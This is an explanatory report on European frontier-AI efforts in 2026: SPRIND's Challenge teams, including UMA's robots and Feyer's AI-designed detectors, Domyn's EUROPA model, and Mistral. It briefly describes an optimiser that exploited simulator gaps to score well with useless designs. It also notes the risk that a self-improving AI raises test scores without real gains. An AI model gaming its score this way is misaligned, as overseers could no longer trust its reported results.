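An older paper from Martius's group, *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius, 2022), covers the step from prediction to action. The system first played with objects without a task, using its world model to look for actions that would lead to something new, and the new experiences improved the model. It could then plan how to stack, flip, throw, and pick up and place objects without further training, even when the number of objects changed. This may be the kind of "experience" Martius has in mind, and it would be much cheaper than paying people to demonstrate every task.

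### UMA and its robots

Rémi Cadène founded UMA, short for Universal Mechanical Assistant, in October 2025 with Pierre Sermanet, Simon Alibert and Rob Knight, according to The Star's *Ex-Tesla scientist unveils plans for European humanoid robot* (2026). The company has about 30 employees. Its headquarters and AI laboratory are in Paris, a team in Geneva is developing its robot's hand, and a team in London is looking for customers, French Tech Journal's *UMA Shows Its Hand* reports.

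The company has close ties to Hugging Face's robotics work. Cadène worked on Tesla's Optimus humanoid before joining Hugging Face in 2024, where he led the development of LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, according to Electrek's *Ex-Tesla Optimus scientist unveils European humanoid robot startup*. Alibert co-founded LeRobot, and Knight designed the SO-100, a widely used open-source robot. Sermanet came from Google DeepMind.

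UMA has not disclosed how much it has raised. At its launch in December 2025, it mentioned only a "significant first round", and Cadène declined to give a figure in July. Le Recul's *Le robot humanoïde français tient debout. C'est la partie facile* puts the amount at $40 million without giving a source. The investors include the venture capital firm Greycroft, the French billionaire Xavier Niel and Yann LeCun, whose company AMI Labs also works on world models. If the $40 million is right, SPRIND's €3 million for Stage 1 is a small addition for UMA. The announcements about Ontic Labs mention no funding other than SPRIND's.

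In July 2026, UMA showed journalists a prototype of Northstar, its planned humanoid. The robot kept its balance when Cadène poked it with a stick. Le Recul reports that a safety cable held the robot during demonstrations, and that a French television report gave its height as 1.60 m and its weight as 50 kg. UMA is aiming for about 40 kg so that the robot does less damage if it hits someone. At the same speed, a 40 kg robot has a fifth less kinetic energy than a 50 kg one.

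UMA plans to start with a wheeled warehouse robot, not Northstar, and promised a proof of concept by the end of 2026. Customers would pay a monthly fee for a fleet of robots. UMA says it is talking to about 50 potential customers.

Its videos of robot arms reveal more about the AI than the balancing humanoid does. In one, a pair of arms picks up objects, scans them and puts them in bins, while employees block the arms or move things around. The objects include cables, slippery shampoo bottles and a thin mousepad, all difficult for robots to handle. A neural network controls the motors directly from the camera images.

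Cadène says these systems work reliably for hours, but neither he nor French Tech Journal gives a success rate or says how often someone had to step in. Those numbers matter in a warehouse, where a robot that handles 200 items an hour with 99 percent success still makes two mistakes an hour that someone has to fix.

UMA calls its training method Real-Time Learning. The robot starts with demonstrations of a task, then practises it under an operator's supervision and receives rewards for reaching clearly defined goals. Cadène has not explained the method in more detail, so it is hard to tell how it differs from established combinations of imitation and reinforcement learning. UMA also uses simulation, at least for walking, since it asks for experience with physics simulators in its *Robotics Engineer* job advertisement.

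UMA is also developing its own world model, which is meant to learn by watching what happens around the robot and predict the consequences of each action before the robot moves. The company presents this as one of three safety measures, along with low weight and independent backup systems. The other two are important because a learned model is most likely to be wrong in unusual situations, where many accidents happen.

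### How the two companies compare

| | Ontic Labs | UMA |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Large-scale video and "experiences" | Demonstrations, supervised practice, observation and simulation |
| Main output | Predictions of how a scene will change | Motor commands, with predictions as a safety check |
| Hardware | None announced | Wheeled robot, humanoid and hands |
| Evidence so far | Founders' academic papers | Prototype and videos |

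UMA can collect data from its own robots and improve its hardware and AI together, but it has to pay for motors, repairs and eventually factories. Ontic Labs avoids most of those costs, but it has to get robot data elsewhere and make its model work on machines it did not design.

Robots have different joints, so the same list of joint angles would mean something different for each one. *Render the Robot, Generate the World* (2026) avoids this problem with a model called Doppel, which takes images of the robot making the proposed movement, rather than a list of joint angles, and predicts what happens to the objects around the robot. One set of weights can therefore serve several kinds of robot. This supports the idea behind Ontic Labs, but it also shows that others are already working on it.

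SPRIND's separate €90 million competition, *Next Frontier Robotics*, covers complete robots and components such as grippers, so its teams could become customers of Ontic Labs or competitors of UMA.

### Robot learning elsewhere in 2026

Both companies face strong competition. In April 2026, the American start-up Physical Intelligence introduced π0.7, a model that controls several kinds of robot. It combines a language model from Google with a smaller network that generates movements. A separate world model produces pictures of what the next step should look like.

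According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the π0.7 model folded T-shirts with a two-armed industrial robot in 80 percent of attempts, although Physical Intelligence had collected no folding data on that robot. Experienced human operators did about as well when they first tried the task by remote control.

It is less clear how well π0.7 handles new tasks. It could put a sweet potato in an air fryer only when a person guided it through the steps. Its training data also included a robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside. Physical Intelligence acknowledges that its dataset is too large for it to be certain which tasks are new.

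In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory trained a single system to predict video and control a robot. *InternW0* (2026) describes a large network that predicts what will happen over a longer period and a small, faster one that chooses movements. The small network reuses the large one's calculations and adjusts them to what the robot currently observes, so the system does not have to repeat the full prediction for every movement. The researchers tested it on tasks including a 15-stage chemical synthesis.

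UMA also has a larger competitor in Europe. In October 2026, the German company NEURA Robotics (2026) introduced a model that uses touch and sound in addition to vision and runs on five of its robots. It also announced a live demonstration of a humanoid completing an eleven-minute laundry task without help. Le Recul reports that UMA's German competitor, presumably NEURA, has raised $1.4 billion, 35 times the amount it reports for UMA.

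The main disagreement is about how much robot data a useful robot needs. 1X (2026), which makes home robots, argues that models built on language and images need tens of thousands of hours of expensive robot data to learn tasks that people find simple. It therefore prefers world models that learn physics from video. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* is more sceptical. It argues that general world-model labs are betting that robot data will never be sufficient and that they have many years to find an alternative.

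The T-shirt result suggests that data from some robots can already help other robots, which weakens the case for relying mainly on video. But π0.7 also uses a world model, so the two approaches are starting to merge. Ontic Labs would need to show that its model makes robots better than the world models their manufacturers already have. For UMA, a convincing result would be a robot that learns a new warehouse task with a tenth of the demonstrations and practice that a competitor's robot needs.

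## How Feyer uses AI to design hardware

Feyer, the other Tübingen company in the Challenge, wants AI to invent hardware, an aim Cyber Valley describes as "automated physical invention". Mario Krenn, its scientific director, founded the company with Jonathan Klimesch and Sören Arlt.

Feyer names five fields for its hardware design: photonics (devices that control light, such as lasers and optical chips), quantum technology, microscopy, semiconductor manufacturing and energy. Krenn told the University of Tübingen that his group had spent more than ten years on AI that designs physics experiments, and that Feyer would bring the technology to industry. The announcements don't mention any products or customers, so the founders' papers are the best source on how the technology works.

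### Searching for a better detector

The clearest example is *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023), which describes a search for new designs for gravitational-wave detectors. Gravitational waves are ripples in space from events such as black hole collisions. The American observatory LIGO detects them by sending laser light down two 4 km arms. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms very slightly, which changes the light that comes back.

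Krenn and his co-authors first had to describe all the possible detectors in a form that a computer could search. Ten mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, too many to optimise one by one. So the researchers built a single large template, a grid of cells that each contain a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. A template with nine cells has up to 187 adjustable numbers, such as distances, laser powers and how much light each mirror lets through. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so the software can gradually turn one layout into another by changing these numbers.

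Next, an established simulator called Finesse calculates each design's sensitivity at 100 frequencies. The software turns the results into a score, called the loss, which should be as low as possible:

loss = −∫ log S(f) df + α × damage penalty + β × detector penalty

Here S(f) is the sensitivity at frequency f, where higher is better. The penalties, weighted by α and β, rise steeply if too much laser power passes through a mirror or reaches the light detector. Because of the logarithm, a tenfold improvement over a tenth of the frequency range counts as much as a 26 percent improvement over the whole range.

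An optimiser called Urania then improves the designs. It starts with thousands of them, many completely random, and works on 1,000 at once. For each run, it picks a design, favouring the better ones, and changes it slightly at random. It then adjusts the design's numbers in the direction that lowers the loss. The search took about 1.5 million CPU-hours, or roughly 170 years on a single processor. Progress came in jumps, with long periods of little improvement before Urania found a new strategy.

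The last step is to work out why a design succeeds. Software sets each part to let through as much or as little light as possible, and keeps the change if the design's sensitivity barely falls. This removes most of the unnecessary complexity, and physicists analyse what remains by hand.

### What the search found

Krenn and his co-authors compared their designs with Voyager, a planned successor to today's LIGO detectors. They first optimised more than 50 of Voyager's own settings for each target, so a new design could win only by having a better layout. The paper gives the number of winning designs as 50, but its breakdown adds up to 59:

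| Target | Frequencies | Winning designs | Largest gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 Hz | 7 | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 10 | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 3 | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 39 | 5.3 times |

The gains are smaller on average, with the best supernova design 1.6 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager and the best neutron star design 4.1 times as sensitive. Even so, a detector with 4.1 times the range in every direction covers about 69 times (4.1³) the volume of space, so it should detect about 69 times as many events.

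Most of the designs that the researchers analysed have an unusual feature in common, which is that each arm has its own laser. The general-use design uses a 36-watt laser for each arm, while Voyager splits the light from one 152-watt laser between its two arms. Using separate lasers leaves one fewer thing to control. The supernova design uses mirrors that weigh only 10 grams and are pushed around by the light. According to the simulation, they amplify the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise.

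All these detectors exist only in simulation. Their largest gain is below the tenfold improvement SPRIND required teams to promise, though Feyer could have chosen another measure, such as the time or computing needed to find a good design.

### Language models that write design programs

Urania produces one design at a time, and a person still has to find the general principle behind it. Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024) tried to automate that step in *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*. They worked on experiments that produce entangled photons, particles of light that physicists can only describe together. In one well-known family of entangled states, all the photons are in mode 0 and, at the same time, all are in mode 1. The family has a version for four photons, another for six, and so on. The computation needed to design each experiment separately increases steeply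 with the number of photons.

The researchers therefore trained a small language model, with 133 million weights, to write a Python program that produces the right experiment for any size. It is easier to calculate the quantum states that a program's experiments produce than to find a program from its states, so software wrote millions of random programs, ran each for three sizes and calculated the resulting states. The model then learned from 56 million of these examples to work out the program from the three states.

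Arlt and his co-authors tested the model on 20 families that physicists had already studied for other reasons. It solved all four for which people already knew a general design and two of the 16 for which nobody did. For six others, its programs worked for the first three sizes and then failed. For the remaining eight, they failed earlier. Some of the 14 unsolved families may have no solution with the parts the researchers allowed.

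The tests covered five sizes, up to 12 photons, so they do not prove that the programs work for every size. But a physicist can read the code and see which building block it repeats. This is much easier than finding a pattern in a list of mirror settings.

The group later added a general-purpose model to choose the problems. *Towards autonomous quantum physics research using LLM agents* (Arlt, Gu and Krenn, 2025) describes AI-Mandel, a system in which copies of OpenAI's o4-mini propose ideas, criticise them and write instructions for PyTheus, the group's specialised design tool. PyTheus found designs for 184 of the 187 ideas that passed the system's own checks. The physicists judged seven the most interesting and developed two into separate papers.

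While analysing one of those two, they realised that it contained a new form of quantum teleportation, which AI-Mandel had not identified. This may be partly because AI-Mandel used o4-mini, which is far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

At least one of the ideas builds on a technique that has worked in a laboratory. A team including Krenn published an experiment in 2024 that entangled independent photons without the resources physicists had thought necessary. AI-Mandel extended the technique to the error-protected states that quantum computers use. Arlt, Gu and Krenn report no laboratory test of the extension or of the other six designs.

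### When the simulator is wrong

An optimiser will use any gap between the simulator and reality. When the researchers tested detectors at fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania produced designs with very narrow peaks in sensitivity at exactly those frequencies. These designs scored well but would have made poor detectors.

The same behaviour can lead to real discoveries. Krenn began this kind of search in 2014, with a program that modelled what each optical part in his laboratory did to light. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), he expected each of two light sources to produce one pair of photons. Instead, the program found an arrangement in which it is fundamentally undetermined which source the photons came from, and this produced a result that had seemed impossible. A surprising design may be an invention or a simulation error, and Feyer will need experts and experiments to tell which.

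The main comparison of the detector designs with Voyager leaves out thermal noise, the tiny random movements of warm mirror coatings. When Krenn and colleagues calculated this noise for their simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in designs with short cavities, the spaces where light bounces between mirrors. They optimised again with a minimum cavity length of 5 m instead of 10 cm, which helped, but the general-use design still needs better coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies. Their solution is to include more of these effects in the score from the start, and they say some designs in their public collection beat Voyager even with thermal and seismic noise included.

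Some designs would also be hard to build. The two lasers feeding the arms would have to stay almost perfectly in step, which may be beyond current technology. The researchers suggest splitting one laser near the centre instead. Simplifying the neutron star design halved its sensitivity, which would cut the volume of space it covers to one-eighth.

Other researchers have gone further in making computer-designed devices practical, especially in photonics. *Inverse design for scalable photonic systems*, by Schul, Mason and colleagues, describes two decades of progress from test devices made in university laboratories towards larger systems. In a project reported by Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), researchers designed the algorithm to account for the smallest feature a factory can make and the usual manufacturing errors. Feyer could do the same, but in photonics it would be entering an established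 field.

### A simulator for every field

Krenn and his co-authors say their approach can work wherever there is a huge number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a clear measure of success. They expect other areas of fundamental physics, such as dark matter detection, to meet these conditions.

The method may be harder to apply in some of Feyer's industrial fields. Lasers and microscopes are close to what the group already simulates, but a chip factory or an energy system also involves chemistry, heat, wear and cost, and a customer may care about several of these at once. Each field would need its own simulator, checked against real equipment.

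The founders have worked mainly on making simulators faster. In *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Klimesch and Krenn present Differometor. It covers much of the same physics as Finesse but is differentiable, so it can calculate directly how the score depends on every setting. With Finesse, the optimiser has to change one setting at a time and run the simulation again. A design with 187 settings therefore needs about 188 runs for each step, which Klimesch and Krenn call a bottleneck. Differometor gets the same information with about as much computation as a few runs.

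In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) saved time in another way, by training neural networks to imitate the simulator. Neither method adds physics that the original simulator left out.

Some choices also have no in-between values. A designer can make a mirror 1 percent more reflective, but has to choose either silicon or another material. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) therefore combines a differentiable simulator with reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each attempt. Feyer would probably need something similar for industrial products, which involve many choices of material and component.

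Klimesch and Krenn also argue that understanding unconventional designs will require new analysis tools. Manufacturers would have reason to want these tools, since a machine that nobody understands is hard to repair or certify.

### Could a general-purpose model do the same?

An engineer could instead give a leading language model a simulator and ask it to find a good design. *ADAPT for Science*, by a Chinese team (Feng, Ni and colleagues, 2026), tests this most directly, using the same kind of detector template as Krenn's group.

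Their system, ADAPT, uses GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 to improve the search procedure, and draws on a library of 15,409 earlier detector designs. The researchers compared it with standard optimisers and with general-purpose methods in which language models repeatedly rewrite the optimisation program. Every method had the same amount of time to improve each of eight detector layouts that were not in the library. These are the average losses, where lower is better:

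| Method | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Adam, a common optimiser | 0.776 |
| Best general-purpose AI method | 0.540 |
| Best standard optimiser | 0.452 |
| ADAPT's starting designs, then Adam | 0.256 |
| Full ADAPT | 0.204 |

The best general-purpose method did worse than the best standard optimiser, which uses no language model. ADAPT did much better than both, and about nine-tenths of its advantage over Adam came from choosing better starting designs. Specialised knowledge therefore mattered more than a clever search program. When the researchers started the best general-purpose method from a single earlier design, its loss fell only to 0.423.

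This is encouraging for Feyer, but the test was narrow. It covered one kind of device, entirely in simulation, and the time limit did not include developing ADAPT's search procedure. Feng and colleagues also did not let a general-purpose agent study the whole library and choose its own method, which is how an engineer might use one in late 2026.

Like AI-Mandel, ADAPT depends on general-purpose models, so the two approaches are not really alternatives. MetaChat, a system for designing optical devices, combines them in a similar way. Its language-model agents review their own work and choose the next step, while specialised software does the physics calculations (Stanford University, 2025). The software calculates electric and magnetic fields more than a thousand times faster than conventional methods, according to PIC Magazine's *Stanford researchers develop AI framework to accelerate photonic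 chip design*.

AI agents are also designing more parts of a computer system at once. Richter (2026) reports in *CPU-Architektur-Entwurf erzielt in Simulationen bis zu 4,59-fache Effizienz* that agents at the company Architect Labs designed a processor's instruction set, its hardware and the compiler that translates programs for it. The company says that in simulation, the processor does up to 4.59 times as much computing per watt as a simple core of similar size. SPRIND is about to fund more work of this kind through a joint challenge with the Netherlands, which will start with seven teams receiving €2.6 million each, according to IO+'s *Dutch and German agencies pool €40M to speed up AI chip design* (2026).

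General-purpose models could change the preparation most. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that in an early "robot scientist" for yeast genetics, people had engineered the search space, the tests and the hardware in advance. Krenn's group did much the same for its detectors when it designed the template and the score. If a general-purpose agent could build a reliable simulator and a good template for a new field, Feyer could enter new industries much faster, but so could its competitors. Feyer's advantage would then depend on designs and measurements that others lack. The founders' published work cannot provide that advantage, because the detector collection is public and the licence for *Differometor* lets anyone use the simulator commercially.

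## Other European attempts to build frontier AI

SPRIND is spreading €125 million over ten unusual ideas. The European Commission is instead lending public supercomputers to a single consortium to train a very large but conventional language model. Private investors have put much more money into companies including AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence, Recursive Superintelligence and Mistral.

### The EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge

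The European Commission launched its Frontier AI Grand Challenge on 13 February 2026, ten weeks after SPRIND announced its competition. The Commission's partner is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy and share supercomputers. The call for proposals, the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), offered support to one project and asked for a model that would outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks.

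Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) summarises the rules. Each bid's leader had to be a private company established in the EU and controlled from there. It also needed a record of building models with more than 100 billion parameters (weights) and expertise in all the official EU languages. The new model must have at least 400 billion parameters and comply with the EU's AI Act, and the winner must publish the model's weights and architecture.

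Few of SPRIND's ten teams could have led a bid, because four are British or Swiss and a start-up founded in 2026 is unlikely to have already trained a model with 100 billion parameters. The winning plan would probably have done badly with SPRIND's jury because it relies so heavily on scale.

Marchandon points out in *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year* that a minimum size is easy to check but doesn't guarantee quality. The Commission also encouraged applicants to use a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights at a time. Two models with 400 billion weights can therefore differ greatly in how much computing they need and how well they perform.

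The European Commission announced on 19 June that the EUROPA consortium had won (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The Commission had planned to announce the result in May. Domyn, a company from Milan, leads the consortium. According to 葉's *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (2026), its partners include two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, IAIS and IIS, and it plans a model with about 500 billion parameters.

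### A prize of computing time

The prize is up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year, on one or more of its machines suited to AI (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The maximum equals the use of all EuroHPC's machines for about nine days. The winner also gets access to support services, but the published terms list no cash.

That may be enough to train the model once. A common rule of thumb for the number of calculations is:

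calculations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens in the training text

Domyn recently trained Domyn Edge, a small model with 4 billion weights, on 13 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3 × 10²³ calculations. If EUROPA's model has 500 billion weights, uses 40 billion of them for each token and is trained on the same amount of text, it would need ten times as much computing as Domyn Edge. If it used all 500 billion weights for every token, it would need 125 times as much.

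JUPITER in Germany, EuroHPC's most powerful machine, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, so 2.5 percent is 600 chips. If each chip performed 3 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 600 would finish training the mixture-of-experts version in about seven months. The version that used all its weights would take almost seven years. The prize could therefore plausibly support one efficient training run, but it leaves little room for failed runs, experiments and the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

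Domyn also has its own cluster of 5,760 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres*. That is nearly ten times as many chips as in 2.5 percent of JUPITER. If Domyn uses much of that cluster for EUROPA, the public prize would supply the smaller part of the project's computing. EuroHPC's next very large machine, Alice Recoque, will arrive only in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), so it may come too late to help much.

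An earlier EU competition spread its prize more widely. CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* reports that four start-ups, including the translation companies Unbabel and Tilde, shared €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours. EuroHPC then found computing time for a fifth. In *Sovereign Compute*, aicentral attributes the change to a belief that a frontier model needs concentrated resources, and warns that the EU has no fallback if EUROPA fails. Concentration makes sense for this kind of model, since five half-trained language models would be much less useful than one finished one. SPRIND can split its money because its teams are testing ideas that should show some promise at a small scale.

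### Domyn and its backers

Domyn started in 2016 as iGenius. It sells AI to banks, governments and heavy industry, which often want to run models on their own machines to keep sensitive data in-house. This was probably an advantage in a competition about European control of AI.

The company has also trained large models before. heise's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists Domyn Large, with 263 billion parameters, and the older Colosseum 355B. A model with 500 billion parameters would be larger than either, but not far beyond the sizes Domyn has already trained. The quality of Domyn's models is harder to judge. Domyn (2026) describes another of them, Domyn Small, as comparable to competitors' models of similar size. That is respectable but well short of what the Commission asked for.

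Domyn would not tell Marchandon how it is funding the project. Domyn's backers include the Abu Dhabi technology company G42, the Italian asset manager Eurizon Capital, the Dutch bank Rabobank and the American bank BNY. Since the rules require EU control, G42 presumably has only a minority stake.

In August 2026, Domyn raised about $1.1 billion to expand Colosseum, a supercomputer in southern Italy that it built with Nvidia. *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that roughly 90 percent of this was borrowed, leaving about $110 million that Domyn does not have to repay. Domyn needs much more money. *AI firm Domyn bets on regulated industries to chase $1 trillion future* (Sergie, 2026) reports that the company said it aimed to spend $10 billion over three years on a supercomputer in Italy, with Nvidia and G42 as partners.

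The company leading the EU's most prominent sovereign AI project depends on American chips and Gulf money, and distributes a model through Microsoft. This is less contradictory than it sounds, because anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it even if Nvidia, G42 or Domyn later withdraws. But Europe would still need to buy chips to run the model and train its successor.

### Schedule and progress

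By late October 2026, Domyn had begun training on EuroHPC's machines and planned to present the model in June 2027, just before its year of computing time ends. Portfolio's *Bármikor lekapcsolhatják Európát az Egyesült Államok gigacégei* (2026) took these details from a Financial Times interview with Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka. EUROPA has therefore not delivered a frontier model as of December 2026, but its model is due more than a year before SPRIND's finalists complete their prototypes.

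Domyn Edge is the closest precedent for EUROPA. According to EuroHPC JU's *Domyn Edge*, the project received 5 million node-hours on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, for six months from July 2025 (a node is one of the many computers that make up a supercomputer). Domyn released the model on 20 October 2026, about nine months after that period ended. EUROPA's model is more than 100 times as large, and Domyn plans to release it without such a delay.

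Domyn Edge also shows how hard it is to promise to beat the best models. Its stated competitors were small models such as Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, which were already old when it came out. EUROPA faces the same problem in a faster-moving part of the field, because the leading labs will release more models before June 2027.

EUROPA may contribute most through its language coverage. Domyn Edge was meant to reason well in English, French, Spanish, German and Italian. EUROPA has to add 19 more official languages, including some with very little digital text, such as Maltese. A model that handled all 24 well could be valuable to public administrations even if it were worse at mathematics or programming than the best American models. In June, Sharka expected the first data agreements with governments within weeks, and this data could help with the smaller languages.

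Sharka also promised Marchandon that the model would be fully open source and reproducible. That goes beyond the weights and architecture the rules mention, because other researchers would also need Domyn's code and its data, or a description of the data, to reproduce the training.

According to Marchandon's summary, companies and governments could run the model on their own machines "at no cost", but that can only mean no licence fee. The 500 billion weights take up 500 GB at one byte each, so a user would need at least seven chips with 80 GB of memory each just to hold them. A mixture of experts reduces the calculations for each token, but the machine still has to keep all the experts available.

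The EU's prize doesn't cover the cost of serving the model to the public either. Sharka argues that Europe already has enough computing power to train a frontier model, and that serving hundreds of millions of people is the bigger task. In Domyn's *Europe Is Defining Its Place in the AI Race* (2026), Sharka suggests spreading this work across data centres in all 27 member states, which would require a great deal of new infrastructure.

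Building even a mediocre model could leave useful expertise and infrastructure behind. Domyn (2026) quotes Sharka as saying that these matter more than the model itself. SPRIND could make a similar argument about teams that leave its Challenge early. In both cases, much would depend on whether the people stay in Europe and keep working on AI.

### AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Recursive Superintelligence

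The three private labs SPRIND cites have technical aims much closer to those of its own teams. AMI Labs in Paris, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, works on world models, as Ontic Labs and UMA do. Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's company in London, focuses on reinforcement learning rather than imitating human text. Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo at DeepMind. Recursive Superintelligence, also in London, aims to have AI take over the work of improving AI.

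Of these approaches, reinforcement learning is the most proven. In Go, a program can play millions of games against itself, and the rules determine who has won. Medicine and business have no equivalent rules for judging decisions, and a wrong decision can take years to show up. AMI Labs has to deal with prediction errors, which accumulate in every world model. An AI that improves AI needs a reliable way to tell real improvements from changes that only raise a test score.

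Together, the three labs raised more than $2.7 billion. Ineffable's $1.1 billion is more than 30 times what a SPRIND finalist can get, and unlike a SPRIND team, the company can plan with that money from the start.

When SPRIND cited the three labs, it did not name their investors, so it is unclear whether the labs have the European majority ownership that Otterbach wants. The British state has a stake in Ineffable, but SPRIND's Challenge money does not give Germany a stake in any of the ten teams.

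### Mistral

Mistral, based in Paris, is the established European developer of large language models. It already has what SPRIND hopes its winners will have by 2028, including large industrial customers and access to billions in capital. It was valued at $13.7 billion in early 2026, according to aicentral, and at more than €21 billion by October, according to Politico as cited in *Streit um KI-Souveränität in Europa*.

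Mistral is also building its own computing capacity. aicentral reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million early in the year for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips, more than twice as many as in Domyn's cluster. Lenders will make a loan this large when a company has chips and customer contracts to back it. Most of SPRIND's teams have neither, so they need investors who are willing to lose their whole investment.

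Mistral had also exceeded the EU competition's size requirement before the competition began. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, is an open mixture-of-experts model with 675 billion weights, of which it uses about 41 billion for each token. EUROPA will therefore not be Europe's first open model on this scale, but it could add all the official EU languages and a training process that others can repeat.

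Despite its size, Europe lags behind the United States and China. In *Where is Europe's AI boom?*, Keynes writes that only one of the 64 top large language models is European. Keynes also mentions a proposal to catch up by spending roughly €800 billion over three years, and compares it to an amateur jogger's dream of becoming an Olympic sprinter. That sum is about 6,400 times the budget of SPRIND's Challenge.

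Cursdeguvernare.ro's *Directorul general Mistral* reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in a November interview that manufacturing was the company's largest market. He pointed to its partnerships with Airbus and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Mistral's other customers include the French armed forces ministry and the European Patent Office, according to Clubic.

Mistral has also lost customers to Chinese models. The German search engine Ecosia dropped it, and Ecosia's chief executive said the switch halved costs and improved overall performance. One customer proves little about the whole market, but some of the European managers Sharka calls too cautious to buy from young European companies may have found something better and cheaper. EUROPA will face the same competitors, since companies can also download many Chinese models and run them without a licence fee.

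### The dispute over whether to build at all

In autumn 2026, European politicians and executives argued publicly about whether Europe needs its own frontier models. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in September that Europe did not have to develop the technology to get the most value from it. But the Commission had chosen EUROPA three months earlier to develop such models.

Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal software company Legora, said that trying to build a competitive frontier lab now was "very wishful thinking" and that he would rather Europe concentrate on making money from the technology. Mensch replied in a post titled "Build or surrender" that a Europe that only builds applications would be left with "leftovers" and a large trade deficit. Jarek Kutylowski of the German translation company DeepL agreed with Mensch. He said companies already spend some of what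 they used to pay software engineers on AI models, and without European models that money goes to the United States.

All three have a commercial interest in their answer. Mistral and DeepL sell models, while Legora sells tools for law firms and benefits from choosing the best model from any supplier. The arguments are still worth considering separately, because the case for secure access is stronger than the case for winning the market.

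Europe's access to American models has already proved unreliable. Clubic reports that foreign nationals temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in 2026, and that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages at the White House's request. A hospital or ministry that relies on such a model could lose access to it because of a decision in Washington.

But to protect against this, a hospital only needs a model that is good enough and that it can run itself, not the best in the world. An open model from China might do. Marchandon notes that Italy and Czechia restrict remote use of DeepSeek's models but allow organisations to host them locally. EUROPA would offer a European alternative for those who don't trust Chinese training data or who need one of the smaller languages. It would be most useful if China stopped publishing its best models, and Mensch warns that both China and the United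 States could restrict exports.

SPRIND's Costard agrees with Junestrand that Europe cannot catch up with today's leaders by copying them, and with Mensch that it needs labs of its own. For both views to be right, a new approach would have to succeed.

The German government has since sided with the builders. In November 2026, it presented a plan to help create at least three European frontier labs by 2030, the same number SPRIND wants. Mensch welcomed the ambition but said AI strategy has to be European. He said Europe has enough talent but too little capital and computing power. Costard, by contrast, thinks Europe's main problem is turning research into companies. If Mensch is right, SPRIND's coaching and milestones will help the teams less than a large investor would.

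### How the approaches compare

Two smaller public programmes resemble parts of the Challenge. SPRIND's chip design competition with the Dutch agency NADI has €40 million to spend over 20 months. Britain is spending £60 million over six years on two university-led labs, BOLD and SOFAIR, which look for cheaper and more open kinds of AI, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab*.

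EUROPA is the easiest of the larger efforts to judge, because by summer 2027 anyone should be able to download its model and compare it with others. The model is likely to be usable but probably won't change the field. SPRIND accepts a much higher chance of failure in return for a small chance of a real lead. The two programmes could help each other. For example, a SPRIND team could use EUROPA's open weights to test a more efficient way of building language models.

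EUROPA has to give its model away, so European companies benefit even if Domyn never makes a profit from it. SPRIND's teams, however, can keep their results secret, and Europe benefits mainly if they grow into successful companies and stay in Europe.

| Effort | Money or computing | Bets | Technical direction | Openness | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPRIND's Challenge | €125 million | 10, falling to 3 | Alternatives to today's AI | Teams decide | Teams keep their shares; headquarters must be in an eligible country |
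| EU Frontier AI Grand Challenge | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year; no cash listed | 1 | Very large language model in 24 languages | Open weights and architecture required | An EU-controlled company must lead |
| AMI Labs | More than $1 billion | 1 | World models | Company decides | Private shareholders |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | 1 | Reinforcement learning | Company decides | Private shareholders and the British state |
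| Recursive Superintelligence | $650 million | 1 | AI that improves AI | Company decides | Private shareholders |
| Mistral | Valued at over €21 billion; $830 million loan for computing | 1 | Large language models, often for industry | Some models open | Private shareholders |

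## Can €125 million lead to frontier labs?

SPRIND's July press release presented ten teams that would "take on the world's leading AI labs". But most of the bets with public details would, if they worked, produce a company that is very good in one field.

### What the teams are betting on

Five of the teams have disclosed enough, directly or through their founders' papers, to compare their plans. None of them relies mainly on internet text. Weight Space Labs learns from other neural networks, Aionic Labs from sensor readings, Ontic Labs from video, UMA from its own robots and Feyer from physics simulators. This is sensible for small companies, since the large labs already have the text and can pay for far more computing to learn from it.

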